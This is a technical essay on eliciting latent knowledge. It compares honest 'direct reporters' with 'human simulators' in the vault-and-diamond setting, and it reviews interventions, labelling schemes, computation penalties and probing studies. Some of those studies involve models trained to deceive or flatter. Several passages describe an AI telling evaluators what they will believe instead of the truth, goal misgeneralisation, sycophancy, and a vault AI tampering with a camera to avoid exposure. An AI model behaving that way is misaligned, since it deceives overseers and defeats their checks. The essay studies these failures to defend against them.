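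The standard example of a failure is the placebo effect. An experimenter gives patients a drug that does nothing, but receiving it makes them expect to recover. That expectation helps, so the drug appears to work. The corresponding mistake in the vault would be an edit that removes the diamond and also pushes the observer prediction towards "gone". The evidence-only simulator should answer "safe" after the joint change, but with this faulty edit it would answer "gone" and look like a direct reporter.

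An intervention meant to change only the diamond's location can easily also change the prediction of what a person believes. If a researcher copies the internal values for "no diamond" from a run in which a burglar smashed the door in full view of the camera, those values may also encode that anyone watching would have noticed. Or a single group of neurons may contribute to both the location and the prediction, as in Yudkowsky's worry about a strawberry concept that already contains someone's reaction to the strawberry. In *Interventions and Causal Inference*, Eberhardt and Scheines require an intervention to be a direct cause of its target and of nothing else. They note that standard methods for discovering causal structure have to be adapted for "fat-hand" interventions, which change two variables at once.

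Eberhardt and Scheines also distinguish hard interventions from soft ones. A hard intervention cuts a variable off from its usual causes, as when a coin toss decides who gets a treatment. A soft intervention adds another influence and leaves the usual causes in place. Giving people an extra $10,000 a year is soft, because their income still depends on their education and background. All five changes in the vault model are hard. A soft change might give the predictor a plan that makes a theft more likely and let it compute the rest. This keeps the network closer to its normal operation, but the plan might also change whether anyone tampers with the camera or leaves visible damage, so the researcher would not know which of these had changed the answer.

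When a researcher sets a predictor's internal estimate of the diamond to "absent" but leaves in place all the footage and inferences that led it to "present", the new estimate also conflicts with that evidence. Eberhardt and Scheines report a similar problem for people, in an argument by the philosopher John Campbell that nobody can perform a hard intervention on a belief. One can make a person believe something, but the belief will still depend on what the person believed before, or else it is doubtful that this is still the same person.

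A clean intervention may not exist. In *Direct Cause*, Eberhardt gives an example of a causal relation for which no intervention meets the usual standard, and finds that every repair to the standard removes something that made it attractive. So a researcher who can't find a clean way to change the diamond can't conclude from this that the answer is independent of it.

### Finding the diamond without trusting the reporter

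The variables in the small model are labeled, but in a trained network the researcher has to find them, and using the reporter's answers to do so would be circular. For example, $O$ is the variable that flips the evidence-only simulator's answer. If the researcher concluded from this that $O$ represented the diamond, the simulator would follow the mislabeled variable under every change and look like a direct reporter.

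Using labelled examples instead has the same problem as training. $S$ and $O$ are equal in every ordinary state where people are right, so a search for whatever matches the labels can't distinguish them. The predictor's own forecast helps more. With the camera uncovered, setting $S$ to 0 removes the diamond from the predicted picture, whereas editing the picture doesn't change $S$. The cover, $T$, can be harder to find because it affects the picture only when the diamond is gone. Setting $T$ to 1 then turns a picture of an empty pedestal into a picture of a diamond. These checks use only the predictor, so they are independent of the reporter, but they wouldn't be if the reporter chose the change.

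The checks still assume that the network has something like a diamond variable to set. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) explain that a concept is typically spread over many neurons, which also contribute to other concepts, so replacing the neurons outright would change several concepts at once. The usual remedy is to translate the neurons' values into a new set of variables, change one of those, and translate back, so the result depends on the translation. The new value can come from a run on another input, which Geiger and colleagues call an interchange intervention.

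Finding a translation shows very little if any translation is allowed. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that under reasonable assumptions any neural network can be mapped onto any algorithm. Sufficiently flexible translations could therefore make the same network appear to implement either the direct reporter or the simulator. Most researchers allow only linear translations because they hypothesize that networks encode features linearly. But Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a translation may be once researchers drop that restriction.

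Even a linear search can find directions that a network doesn't normally use to produce its answers. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted pathways in four language models and tested distributed alignment search, which learns the direction in a network's internal values that behaves like a chosen variable. The planted pathways did nothing on any of the benchmark prompts, so the models behaved as before. When Liu and Chen barred the search from using the directions that carried the genuine signal, it still found directions that produced the expected answers, mostly through the planted pathways. By analogy, an edit that changes the answer from "safe" to "gone" as intended may be unrelated to how the network normally represents the diamond.

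### Reaching a state the predictor could be in

In an ordinary run, the diamond is never absent while the camera is uncovered and the picture shows a diamond. Training doesn't teach the network to handle this combination sensibly, so its answer may reveal little about how it normally works. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that common intervention methods often produce internal states outside a network's natural range.

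They give a geometric reason. Suppose a network's natural states for some class fill a disc of radius $r$. Combining the horizontal coordinate of the disc's rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of its topmost point gives a point $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre, outside the disc. Combining the diamond's value from one run with the picture from another can also produce an unnatural state.

The new state is harmless for most purposes if the difference has no effect on later layers. But it can also activate a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues construct a small network that sorts inputs into classes A and B by whether the sum of three units is positive. To turn a B into an A, they add the average difference between the two classes. In one of their two cases this works, but only because it activates the third unit, which is inactive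 for every natural A and B. An experimenter who saw the expected change of class might conclude that the network normally tells the classes apart this way.

An edit can also look harmless in one context and cause problems in another. In an extended version of the example, the same edit produces class A when an additional input is below 0.75. When that input is between 0.75 and 1, the network outputs a third class, which it would not naturally produce at those values. Grant and colleagues recommend testing interventions in different contexts, but they acknowledge that nobody can test every context.

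Liu and Chen found that measuring how far edited values lie from natural ones doesn't work well for identifying which successful interventions relied on a planted pathway. They knew which ones did because they could switch the pathways off and see which answers changed. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", the interventions that relied on a planted pathway scored higher than the others on two common distance measures in only 21% to 46% of pairs, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing.

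Their own test confines each neuron later in the network to the values it takes when ordinary inputs lead to the same answer, and measures how much this weakens the decision. When the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of their usual range, the test ranked 82% to 100% of pairs correctly. When every neuron stayed in range and only their combination was unusual, the figure fell to between 39% and 70% on the three larger models. First moving the later values towards similar natural ones raised it to between 73% and 85% in several cases, but it remained close to chance in others. Freezing the picture in the vault model poses this harder problem, because an absent diamond, an uncovered camera and a picture of a diamond are each ordinary values and only their combination is impossible.

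Planted pathways may make the problem look more common than it is. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their usual range. But in unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successes on a grammar task relied on such neurons when Liu and Chen restricted the search at the last word of the prompt. The check can miss unusual combinations of ordinary values, so these figures are weak evidence of how often those occur.

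Removing the diamond and covering the camera together does better on this count, because a theft hidden by a fake is a state the predictor could be in. But this holds only because the small model leaves out how the diamond disappeared. Add a variable $R$ for whether anyone has entered the vault, and suppose a fake can cover the camera only if someone has. A simulator could then read the diamond when $R$ is 0 and the picture when $R$ is 1. This simulator agrees with the evidence-only simulator in every state that can arise. If the researcher removes the diamond and covers the camera but leaves $R$ at 0, it answers "gone" and looks like a direct reporter. To expose it, the researcher also has to set $R$ to 1. A real predictor may have many such variables, and a simulator could use any of them to switch between the diamond and the picture.

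### Knowing what the right answer is

The simplest way to make all those variables consistent is to give the predictor a plan that leads to a real hidden theft, without editing the network. The network is then in a natural state, but the developers may not know that the diamond is gone. Similarly, Friedl and colleagues point out that training feedback can't depend directly on a variable that the developers don't observe. A researcher who instead edits the network to set $S$ to 0 knows the right answer, provided that the edited variable really is $S$. However, the edit may put the network in a state it never reaches on its own.

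The right answer may also be a probability, because a real predictor could still assign some probability to the diamond being present after the edit, for instance if other parts of the network still indicate that it is there. If that probability is 0.3, a direct reporter should answer 0.3, but the blended simulator also answers 0.3 when the theft is certain. To interpret the answer, the researcher needs to find the predictor's probability after the edit without asking the reporter.

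Developers could also stage a theft by taking the diamond out and putting a convincing fake in front of the camera. This would give them a natural state with a known answer, without having to find $S$ or $T$. But it only tests fakes that people know how to make, and the result depends on whose belief the simulator predicts. If the simulator predicts what an ordinary viewer would believe, it answers "safe" and fails the test. If it predicts what the developers believe, and the network can infer that they staged the theft, it answers "gone", as the direct reporter does.

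## What training on correct answers can and cannot guarantee

Developers who stage a theft know the right answer in a case where an ordinary viewer would be wrong. They could use such cases for training as well as testing. A reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer would then make errors, and training would change it. If better labels could exclude every human simulator this way, nobody would need to intervene on the network's internal variables.

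### Labels from people who know more

Christiano and colleagues begin with a trusted person who operates the vault, tries to fool other people watching the video, and then labels the cases. Suppose the camera software has 100 vulnerabilities that a person could find. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. An observer thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that anyone used them, and concludes that the camera is working. A reporter that simulates this observer gets the case wrong, while a direct reporter gets it right if the predictor has recognised the attack.

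However, the observer would have understood the attack if the operator had explained it. A simulator can therefore fit the new labels by predicting a more thorough observer, one who checks for all 100 vulnerabilities. It doesn't have to find every possible trick, which would take too much computation. If the operator exploits something that even the predictor misses, the direct reporter also gives the wrong answer, so neither reporter has an advantage.

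The thorough simulator fails when an attack depends on knowledge that no person has. For example, the vault's AI might corrupt the camera's memory through a physical property of transistors that people don't know about. A human operator could have done this only by accident and would have been as surprised as the observer, so a reporter that predicts the operator's answer would still report that the diamond is safe.

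AI assistants could help people learn more by proposing hypotheses, running experiments and explaining the results. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that these assistants are honest and as capable as their computing budget allows. People could then stage attacks that use the new knowledge, and a simulator of an unaided person would answer questions about those attacks incorrectly. But a simulator of the best-informed person the assistants could produce within that budget would still match every label.

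This simulator misses an attack if the vault's AI has learned something that the assistants lacked the resources to teach. Gradient descent, which adjusts a network's parameters step by step to reduce its errors, may acquire some knowledge with far fewer resources than any process people can follow. For example, a future version of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, might take far fewer resources to train than a system that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. Christiano and colleagues consider this gap plausible but don't prove that it exists. Someone might still show that groups of people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can.

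Their last proposal, imitative generalisation, uses gradient descent to find the change to a person's Bayes net, or model of the world, that would most help people predict the videos. This could close the gap in knowledge, but the best net for prediction might have no variable for a diamond or a robber. It might also keep the old names but change what they refer to, which would be worse if nobody noticed. People using the new net could predict the videos very well and still not know how to label the diamond. They would have to work out which variables correspond to the diamond, which is the problem they started with.

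Each improvement is useful because it makes the simulator right in more situations, but it also makes the remaining simulator harder to expose with a staged theft, because the theft now has to fool a better-informed observer. The causal structure may change too. A reporter could predict what an operator believes by reading the operator's plan from the world state instead of working it out from the video. Labels from the operator could therefore favour a simulator that consults the world state over one that uses only the evidence, and freezing the predicted picture may not expose the simulator that consults the world state.

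Labels could instead come from a simulated vault, where the developers can look up the diamond's location. The Alignment Research Center objects that nobody can build a wide enough range of realistic simulations. If the predictor also trains on real footage, the reporter might answer directly on simulated footage and simulate people on real footage. The Center allows that a simulator of people with unlimited AI help might be too slow or complex for training to find, or might be right about everything. Establishing either would take a new argument.

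### Christiano's second labelling process

Better labels had a more modest role in Christiano's earlier two-head scheme. Requiring the heads to agree offsets the extra bits needed to specify the honest head, but at best the honest head then ties with a simulator. Christiano added a second labelling process to break the tie.

In the simple process, a person in the scene answers questions about what is happening. The complex process collects camera footage, answers from many people and records from computer programs, then works out the best answer with help from machine-learning systems. It can also label imagined situations that a generative model produces.

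The developers build a small dataset on which the simple process is right. A large dataset adds cases in which the complex process has revealed a mistake in the simple one. There might be a tenth as many of these cases as there are in the small dataset. Both heads have to agree on the small dataset, but only the first head, whose answers people will use, has to fit the large one.

Each head could answer honestly, which takes 10,000 bits, or simulate one of the two labelling processes. Christiano supposed that simulating the simple process takes 1,000 bits and the complex one 2,000. As before, $N$ is the number of bits the world model takes.

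| First head | Second head | Total bits |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Simple simulator | $N + 1{,}000$ |
| Honest | Complex simulator | $N + 2{,}000$ |
| Honest | Honest | $N + 10{,}000$ |
| Complex simulator | Simple simulator | At least $N + 2{,}000$, minus what agreement saves |
| Complex simulator | Complex simulator | $N + 2{,}000$ |
| Complex simulator | Honest | $N + 2{,}000$ |
| Simple simulator | Any | Doesn't fit the large dataset |

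The pair in the top row takes 11,000 bits to specify, and the agreement condition saves 10,000 of them. The condition saves nothing for two identical heads, because they agree whatever the people in the world model are like. A simplicity prior makes the top pair $2^{1000}$ times more probable than a pair that takes $N + 2{,}000$ bits.

Christiano described the assumptions behind this result as somewhat heroic. One is that the complex process is harder to simulate. He thought this most likely if the process uses AI assistants, because a model can't easily represent other models as large as itself. But an efficient simulator of the simple process might need equally complicated tricks. Another assumption is that the two simulators agree fairly easily on the small dataset. If random people would make them agree with probability below $2^{-1000}$, agreement would save more than 1,000 bits, and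 the complex simulator paired with the simple one could win.

The small dataset must also be rich enough to save nearly all the bits of the honest head. If agreement saves $s$ bits, the honest pair takes $N + 11{,}000 - s$ bits, which is less than the complex simulator's $N + 2{,}000$ only if $s$ is above 9,000. The scheme therefore fails if it saves less than 90% of the honest head's bits. One reader suggested that the correct saving is 9,000 bits, in which case the honest pair and the complex simulator would tie.

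In a comment on *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, a reader doubted that the dataset could be this rich, because labels that everyone is sure about might not teach a model which of many true facts to mention. That doubt concerns open questions, but in the same post Hubinger found a problem that also affects closed ones. Training can fill the world model with people who never bring about events that would be complicated to describe. For example, they might never choose to live for a million years, so the model never has to specify what they would say if they did. This can be a simpler way to make the heads agree than modelling people correctly.

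### Defining honesty

Friedl and colleagues describe training with a causal influence diagram, a causal graph that includes an AI's decisions and rewards as well as facts about the world. An arrow into a decision represents information the AI has when it decides. In their main example, an AI reads weather reports and answers questions about them. Sunshine, $Y$, affects the measured temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and the AI bases its answer, $D$, on these measurements and the question. Its reward, $U$, depends on whether the answer matches the measurements. No arrow runs directly from sunshine to the reward, because the developers have no record of sunshine to check answers against.

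A variable is observable at a decision if an arrow runs directly from it to that decision; otherwise it is latent. The same variable can be latent for one party and observable for another. Astronomers inferred Neptune's position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but Neptune was latent for them until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. Even with identical observations, an AI may know more than a person. For example, a person may have every distance reading from a drone's laser scanner but be unable to work out the shape of anything in front of the drone. Eliciting latent knowledge concerns the variables that are latent for whoever asks the questions.

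Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if the AI's own model makes no other answer more probable. Write $p(y)$ for the probability that this model gives to the answer $y$ once the AI has made its observations. Giving the answer $y$ is then honest if no possible answer $z$ has a higher probability:

$$p(y) = \max_{z}\, p(z)$$

A football referee who trusts linesmen who are right 99% of the time is honest but not truthful when they are wrong. A referee who overrules a correct call because he wrongly believes the linesmen took bribes is also honest but not truthful.

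This definition doesn't depend on how an AI arrives at its answers. The blended simulator from the small vault model would count as honest if it output only its more likely answer, because that answer always matches the predictor's view of the diamond. The definition also ignores confidence, so an AI that is 51% sure gives the same honest answer as one that is 99% sure. It assumes that people and the AI use the same variables, so it doesn't address the problem of a world model with no variable for a diamond.

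### When rewarding the truth rewards honesty

Developers usually can't see what an AI believes, so they can't reward honesty directly. But if the reward depends on whether an answer is true, the AI maximises its expected reward by giving the answer it thinks most probable. Similarly, a referee whose calls are all checked by a perfect video review does best by following trustworthy linesmen, even though some of those calls will be wrong.

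Friedl and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently capable AI's honest answers are exactly the true ones, provided its observations are enough to determine the answer. The proof uses an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt, which shows that if an AI's regret is small under every change to the environment, its model must be close to the true causal model. Regret, $\delta$, is how far the AI's expected reward falls below the best possible. The true model gives the correct answer a probability of 1, so the AI's model gives it at least $1 - k\delta$ for some constant $k$. Once $k\delta$ is below one half, the correct answer is the AI's best guess.

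The theorem covers almost all environments with a single decision and a single reward, under two further conditions. The best policy has to change with the environment, since otherwise an AI could perform well without learning how the environment works. The AI's answer also must not affect anything else its reward depends on. The theorem would not cover a reporter whose answers changed what happened in the vault and were then scored on the result.

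The theorem concerns which answers are honest, and doesn't guarantee that training produces an AI that gives them in new situations. Friedl and colleagues contrast this with auctions in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Bidders do best by bidding what the item is worth to them, but this incentive works only if the winner receives the item. Developers, however, want an AI to remain honest after training, when no reward depends on its answer.

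### What the impossibility result assumes

To study new situations, Friedl and colleagues add an evaluator, $E$. The evaluator's judgement determines the reward, and the evaluation simulator reports the evaluator's beliefs. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every AI that maximises its reward is dishonest. A mistake is learnable if the AI's best guess about the evaluator's verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. Christiano gives an example in which a labeller miscounts the chairs in a room because one is hidden. If the model doesn't know about the hidden chair either, the wrong label doesn't favour a simulator.

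The proof shows only that the AI copies the evaluator's mistakes during training. An AI that copied those mistakes but answered honestly in all other situations would also satisfy the theorem.

The main impossibility result is about an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training. Let $\mathcal{S}$ be the set of situations available for training; Friedl and colleagues represent each one as a probability distribution over the environment. The theorem assumes that:

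- the reward matches the evaluator's best guess
- this guess is always right on $\mathcal{S}$
- the evaluator makes mistakes in some situation outside $\mathcal{S}$
- the training strategy is indifferent between all the AIs that maximise reward on $\mathcal{S}$

It concludes that training may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest AI.

The proof compares two goals. With $y^*$ as the most probable answer given what the AI observes, they are

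$$U = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } D = y^*\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad\qquad \tilde{U} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } D = E\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

In the vault, $\mathcal{S}$ might contain only clumsy thefts that the evaluator always notices, so both goals reward the same answers there. Outside $\mathcal{S}$, a thief leaves a perfect fake, and $U$ rewards "gone" while $\tilde{U}$ rewards "safe". An AI that pursues $\tilde{U}$ everywhere answers every training question correctly, so an indifferent training strategy may produce it. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, which Friedl and colleagues define as performing optimally for the training goal during training, but performing optimally for a different goal in new situations and very poorly for the training goal.

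The theorem depends heavily on the assumption of indifference. A strategy is indifferent between two AIs if, for all the developers know, it may produce either. The theorem therefore gives no probability for the bad outcome, which could be very unlikely. It also doesn't apply if the developers know that their training algorithm favors the honest AI, perhaps because the honest AI has a shorter description. If the algorithm favors the honest AI but the developers don't know this, the theorem still applies, because indifference is defined by what they know. Real training algorithms favor some solutions over others, but nobody has shown that they favor direct reporters.

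According to the paper's abstract, no feedback-based strategy "that depends only on agent behaviour" can provide a guarantee. This agrees with the theorem only if relying on a known preference for short descriptions counts as depending on something besides behaviour.

The theorem doesn't cover methods that inspect or alter internal variables. Friedl and colleagues define an agent as a rule that gives a policy for each possible change to the environment, and their diagrams contain no variables for the activity inside a network. Their interventions are changes to the environment, such as jamming a wind gauge so that it always shows no wind. The evidence-only and gated simulators from the small vault model give the same answer to every input, so they are the same agent by this definition, even though a researcher can distinguish them by freezing the predicted picture.

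A method that reliably used internal variables to accept direct reporters and reject simulators would not be indifferent, so the theorem's conclusion wouldn't follow. Friedl and colleagues suggest feedback based on interpretability, the study of what happens inside networks, as future work. But a method that uses internal variables can still be indifferent. If developers required every reporter to pass the frozen-picture test, they would exclude the evidence-only simulator but still have no grounds for expecting the direct reporter rather than the gated one.

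### Telling a model how good its evaluator is

Developers who can't find a perfect evaluator could still tell the model how each answer was judged. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* adds a description of the evaluator to every training prompt. In deployment, the prompt describes a better evaluator than any used in training. The model is supposed to learn how the rewarded answer depends on the evaluator, and then work out what the better one would reward.

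In one experiment, researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model, on politically slanted texts. Another model wrote the texts from four editorial perspectives, ranging from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, and each training prompt named the perspective. In deployment, the prompt instead specified an unbiased perspective, which never appeared in training. For comparison, the researchers also trained models on the same texts without perspective labels and with randomly assigned labels. An automated judge then checked whether the models treated opposing political requests alike on 1,350 new pairs of prompts.

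With the correct labels, the model was even-handed on 64.8% of pairs, compared with 49.8% without labels and 49.4% with random ones. The original model, given the unbiased instruction but none of this training, scored 82.0%, though it refused more requests. Correct labels recovered a little less than half of the even-handedness that slanted training had removed. The judge and the model that wrote the training texts came from the same family, so the judge's scores may have been biased towards a familiar style.

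The other experiment is closer to a reporter answering factual questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to say whether a user had added two one-digit numbers correctly. The prompt gave the evaluator's suggestibility, $s$, as a percentage. When the user was wrong, the model received a reward of 1 for saying so and $s$ for agreeing. When the user was right, it received nothing for saying the user was wrong and the larger of 1 and $s$ for agreeing. The value of $s$ ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 in training and was 0 in deployment.

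| Training condition | False agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Random labels | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct labels | 21.6% | 73.8% |

These figures are averages over nine runs per condition. With correct labels, six runs learned to follow the label and three remained sycophantic. The original model was already sycophantic, with 47.4% false agreement and 52.6% accuracy.

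The reward rule helps explain the difference. The average value of $s$ in training is 1, so without labels, a model that agrees with every sum earns as much reward on average as one that corrects the wrong ones. With labels, correcting the user earns more reward whenever $s$ is below 1, which is half of the training range. To do well at $s = 0$, the model only has to continue a rule that training has already rewarded.

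The researchers also chose which version of each model to keep by testing the versions at $s = 0.25$, a value training never used. This required knowing the correct answers under a stricter evaluator than any in training. Developers can know those answers for one-digit sums, but not for a theft they have no way to detect.

The Alignment Research Center had objected to this kind of extrapolation years earlier, in its review of prize entries. Some entrants proposed training on a series of increasingly careful evaluators, $H(1), H(2), \ldots, H(N)$, hoping the model would generalise to the truth. The model could instead learn to simulate a later evaluator, $H(M)$, who is better than any in training but still misses some tampering. Labelling each answer with its evaluator's number prevents the model from using a single $H(M)$ for everything, because it then has to reproduce the earlier evaluators'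 mistakes. But the model can reproduce them by modelling how the training data for each number was produced. If such a model is given a number that the real process could never produce, it might treat the number as an accident and give a bad answer.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* discusses a similar worry, that a model might not believe a description of an implausibly good evaluator. It argues that descriptions give the model useful information about the evaluator during training, so the model has reason to rely on them even when they are hypothetical, but it leaves the question open. The addition experiment can't settle it, because every evaluator in training could have checked the sums, and they differed only in how much they rewarded agreement. The Center's objection concerns evaluators who don't know the answer. A model that correctly simulated an evaluator who is never wrong would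 give the same answers as a truthful reporter, however it computed them. But if the model's idea of a perfect evaluator still missed the best-hidden thefts, its answers might look just as good on every case the developers could check.

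## Making the reporter read earlier variables

A direct reporter and a human simulator can fit correct labels equally well, so something other than the labels has to make training favor the direct reporter. One possible basis is where in the predictor's computation each reporter gets its information. The predictor computes the predicted video last. Christiano and colleagues find it suspicious if a reporter depends on the video, because a direct reporter can use the variables for the diamond itself, which the predictor computes before the video. They therefore consider a penalty for reading late variables.

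### Charging for computation

Under this proposal, the reporter may read any of the predictor's variables, but training penalizes it for all the computation the predictor used to produce the ones it reads. Christiano and colleagues compare this to attaching a question-answering head to every layer of a network and preferring the heads on earlier layers.

This charge alone would leave a loophole. The predictor's inputs are the cheapest things to read, so a reporter could read only those and redo the predictor's work itself for free. Training therefore also charges for the reporter's own computation:

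$$\text{Loss} = \text{error in the answer} + \lambda\,(C_{\text{read}} + C_{\text{own}})$$

Here $C_{\text{read}}$ is the computation needed to reach the variables the reporter reads, $C_{\text{own}}$ is the computation the reporter does itself, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Christiano and colleagues' pseudocode combines the two terms. It gives the reporter only the predictor's inputs and the random numbers used to generate the predictor's samples, then times the reporter. To use a later variable, the reporter has to compute everything that leads to it.

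Suppose the predictor simulates the vault forward in time. To answer a question about a certain moment, a direct reporter needs the simulation only up to that moment. A human simulator needs the rest too, because the person it imitates will have watched the whole video. In the torn-screen example, the direct reporter can answer "gone" once the simulation reaches the theft. The human simulator needs the simulation to continue until the screen tears, because nothing reveals the theft to the person before then. If the theft happens at minute 20, the tear happens at minute 200 and each simulated minute counts as one unit, the direct reporter's variables require 20 units and the human simulator's require 200.

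### When the belief is easier to predict than the truth

Christiano and colleagues' counterexample starts from the behaviour this penalty encourages. If each further variable adds to the penalty, a reporter does best by reading the predictor's variables gradually and stopping as soon as it is confident enough to answer. It can also benefit from searching for an argument that the answer is already certain, perhaps by running a coarser simulation that takes less computation.

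A direct reporter would answer "safe" only after finding an argument that the diamond will be in the room. A shortcut reporter could answer "safe" after finding an argument that either the diamond will be in the room or the person will believe it is. The training labels don't penalise the shortcut, because the person is right in every training case, so training can favour the shortcut if it ever saves computation.

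For example, suppose every question asks about the diamond after 100 simulated minutes, and each minute takes one unit of computation. In one training case in a hundred, the camera freezes on a picture of the diamond at minute 10 and nobody notices. Nobody touches the diamond, so "safe" is the correct label. The direct reporter still has to follow the other 90 minutes to rule out a theft, whereas the shortcut reporter can stop at minute 10. This saves an average of 0.9 units per question, so the shortcut reporter uses less computation overall if looking for the extra kind of argument takes less than 0.9 units per question. In a larger predictor, each minute takes more computation, so the shortcut reporter can search for longer and still use less overall.

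Suppose a robber wants the diamond and begins by rigging the camera to show it in place whatever happens. The robber is competent enough to leave no clue, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. When the simulation reaches the tampering, it is already clear that the person won't believe the diamond has gone, though it may still be unclear whether the robber will take it. The shortcut reporter stops there and answers "safe". The vault's AI might choose to tamper with the camera this way, because the reporter would expose other kinds of tampering.

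The small vault model shows why the order of computation fails as a test. The picture is $O = \max(S, T)$, so once $T = 1$, it shows a diamond whatever the value of $S$. The diamond is upstream of the picture in the causal graph, but the picture can become predictable first. The truth becomes clear before the person's belief in the torn-screen case and after it in the careful-robber case. A reporter that stops early may therefore be a direct reporter or a human simulator. The penalty also does less to discourage a simulator that computes $\max(S,T)$ itself, since it never reads the predicted picture.

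### Restricting what the reporter sees

The Alignment Research Center received 197 entries in its prize contest, and several proposed other ways to use the difference between early and late variables. One idea was to penalize the reporter for the number of variables it reads, however late they come. This fails in much the same way as the original penalty, because determining the person's belief sometimes takes fewer variables than determining the truth. With the careful robber, the tampering alone is enough to predict the belief, but the truth also depends on what the robber does next.

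Another version trains a reconstructor, a model that sees the same variables as the reporter and tries to predict the video from them. Training penalises the reporter if the reconstructor succeeds. This should catch a simulator that reads the whole predicted video, but a simulator may need much less information to predict what a person will believe. For example, a variable recording that the robber will leave no visible trace can be enough to predict that the person will suspect nothing, even though it contains little information about what each frame looks like.

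Developers could instead decide in advance which few variables the reporter reads for each question. In the Game of Life, the cells around a given place and time might be enough. But a predictor could store its knowledge as a list of sentences in some internal language, and the position of the sentence about the diamond might depend on what the predictor had already recorded. A fixed selection would often miss that sentence, and then even a direct reporter couldn't answer. Allowing the reporter to search for the right sentence brings back the problem with letting it choose its own variables.

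To avoid that choice, developers could train many reporters, each on a different random subset of the predictor's variables, and hope that some subsets contain enough for a direct answer but not enough to simulate a person. This is unlikely to work if the direct reporter needs many more variables than the simulator. If the direct reporter needs 1,000 variables and the developers want one subset in a hundred to contain them all, they have to keep each variable with a probability of about 0.995. If a simulator needs three other variables, about 98.6% of the subsets that allow a direct answer will also contain those three. The Center notes that cleverer selection patterns might help somewhat, but expects them to face the same kinds of counterexample.

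The last proposal is to compress the predictor's state before it reaches the reporter. A separate model, the compressor, would keep enough information to answer a large set of questions and discard whatever would let a reconstructor predict the video. This is meant to leave the reporter with too little information about the video to work out what a person would believe. But the compressor could simulate the person itself, predicting their answers to all the questions and storing those as compactly as possible. The stored answers would contain the person's mistakes. They would also take less space than a summary made for a direct reporter, because they leave out everything about the world that means nothing to a person.

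This counterexample is less certain than the others. The simplest way to find the best encoding is to list every possible world, which would take far too much computation, and the Center doesn't know whether there is always an approximation that takes much less. In practice, the Center expects the best compressor to translate directly in some places and imitate people in others.

### The quirky language models

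All these counterexamples describe possible predictors. Language models offer a rough way to check real networks, because they compute in layers, with each layer using the results of earlier ones. Researchers can train a probe (a simple classifier that reads a network's internal values) on each layer to see where the correct answer becomes readable.

An early experiment of this kind used models with deliberate faults. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained 96 quirky models, one for each combination of eight open models and 12 sets of two-choice questions. Each quirky model learned to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to follow a faulty rule when "Bob" appeared. Under Bob's rules, for example, a city is in the northern hemisphere if its longitude is above zero, and the answer to an addition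 problem is right if it equals the correct sum with the first digit raised by one.

Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. On Alice's prompts, the model outputs the correct answer, so the labels fit both a probe for the correct answer and a probe for the output, much as training labels fit both kinds of reporter. On Bob's prompts, probes in middle layers usually kept tracking the correct answer even though the model's output was wrong. Probes in later layers sometimes tracked the output instead.

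They scored each probe by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen true example above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a probe that reverses every ranking scores 0. To compare probes across datasets, they calculated how much of a gap each one closed:

$$\text{Gap recovered} = \frac{\text{AUROC} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{ceiling}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}$$

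The floor comes from a last-layer probe trained to predict Bob's answers on Bob's prompts, and the ceiling from one trained to predict correct answers on Alice's prompts. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between them. In a harder test, Mallen and colleagues trained probes only on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest. The best method still recovered 75% of the gap, with an AUROC of 0.79 compared with a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87.

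These figures come from a rule that favours early layers. Mallen and colleagues used the earliest layer whose probe achieved at least 95% of the best layer's improvement over guessing, measured on the kind of prompt the probe was trained on. The results also depended on prompt wording, and for Mistral 7B, using varied templates lowered the share of the gap recovered, averaged across methods, from 63% to 41%.

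The later layers still contained the correct answer. When Mallen and colleagues trained a probe on Bob's prompts with the correct answers as labels, it scored 0.862 on his hard questions in the last layer, almost the same as the 0.867 on Alice's. But a probe trained only on Alice's prompts didn't reliably distinguish the correct answer from the one the model was about to give.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, reproduced this ambiguity in a simpler game. Each prompt stated a secret bit, 0 or 1, and reinforcement learning rewarded Gemma-2-9B for telling the bit to an ally and its opposite to a rival. A probe trained only on ally prompts read the bit correctly in earlier layers, but in the last layer it scored an average of 0.006 on rival prompts, an almost perfect reversal. A probe trained on both kinds of prompt scored 1.000 there, although it had about twice as many examples.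 To train the second probe, developers would need labelled cases of deception, which they don't have when a theft is undetectable.

The layer at which a probe can read the truth also depends on the question. The probe trained on both kinds of prompt could read a stated bit by layer 4. When a version of Gemma instructed to deceive rivals had to infer the bit by comparing two quantities, the probe was still at chance at layer 16 and reached 1.000 only in later layers. Being able to read the bit doesn't show that the model uses it. When Jayabahu pushed the reward-trained model's internal values along the direction the probe had found, at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals became truthful.

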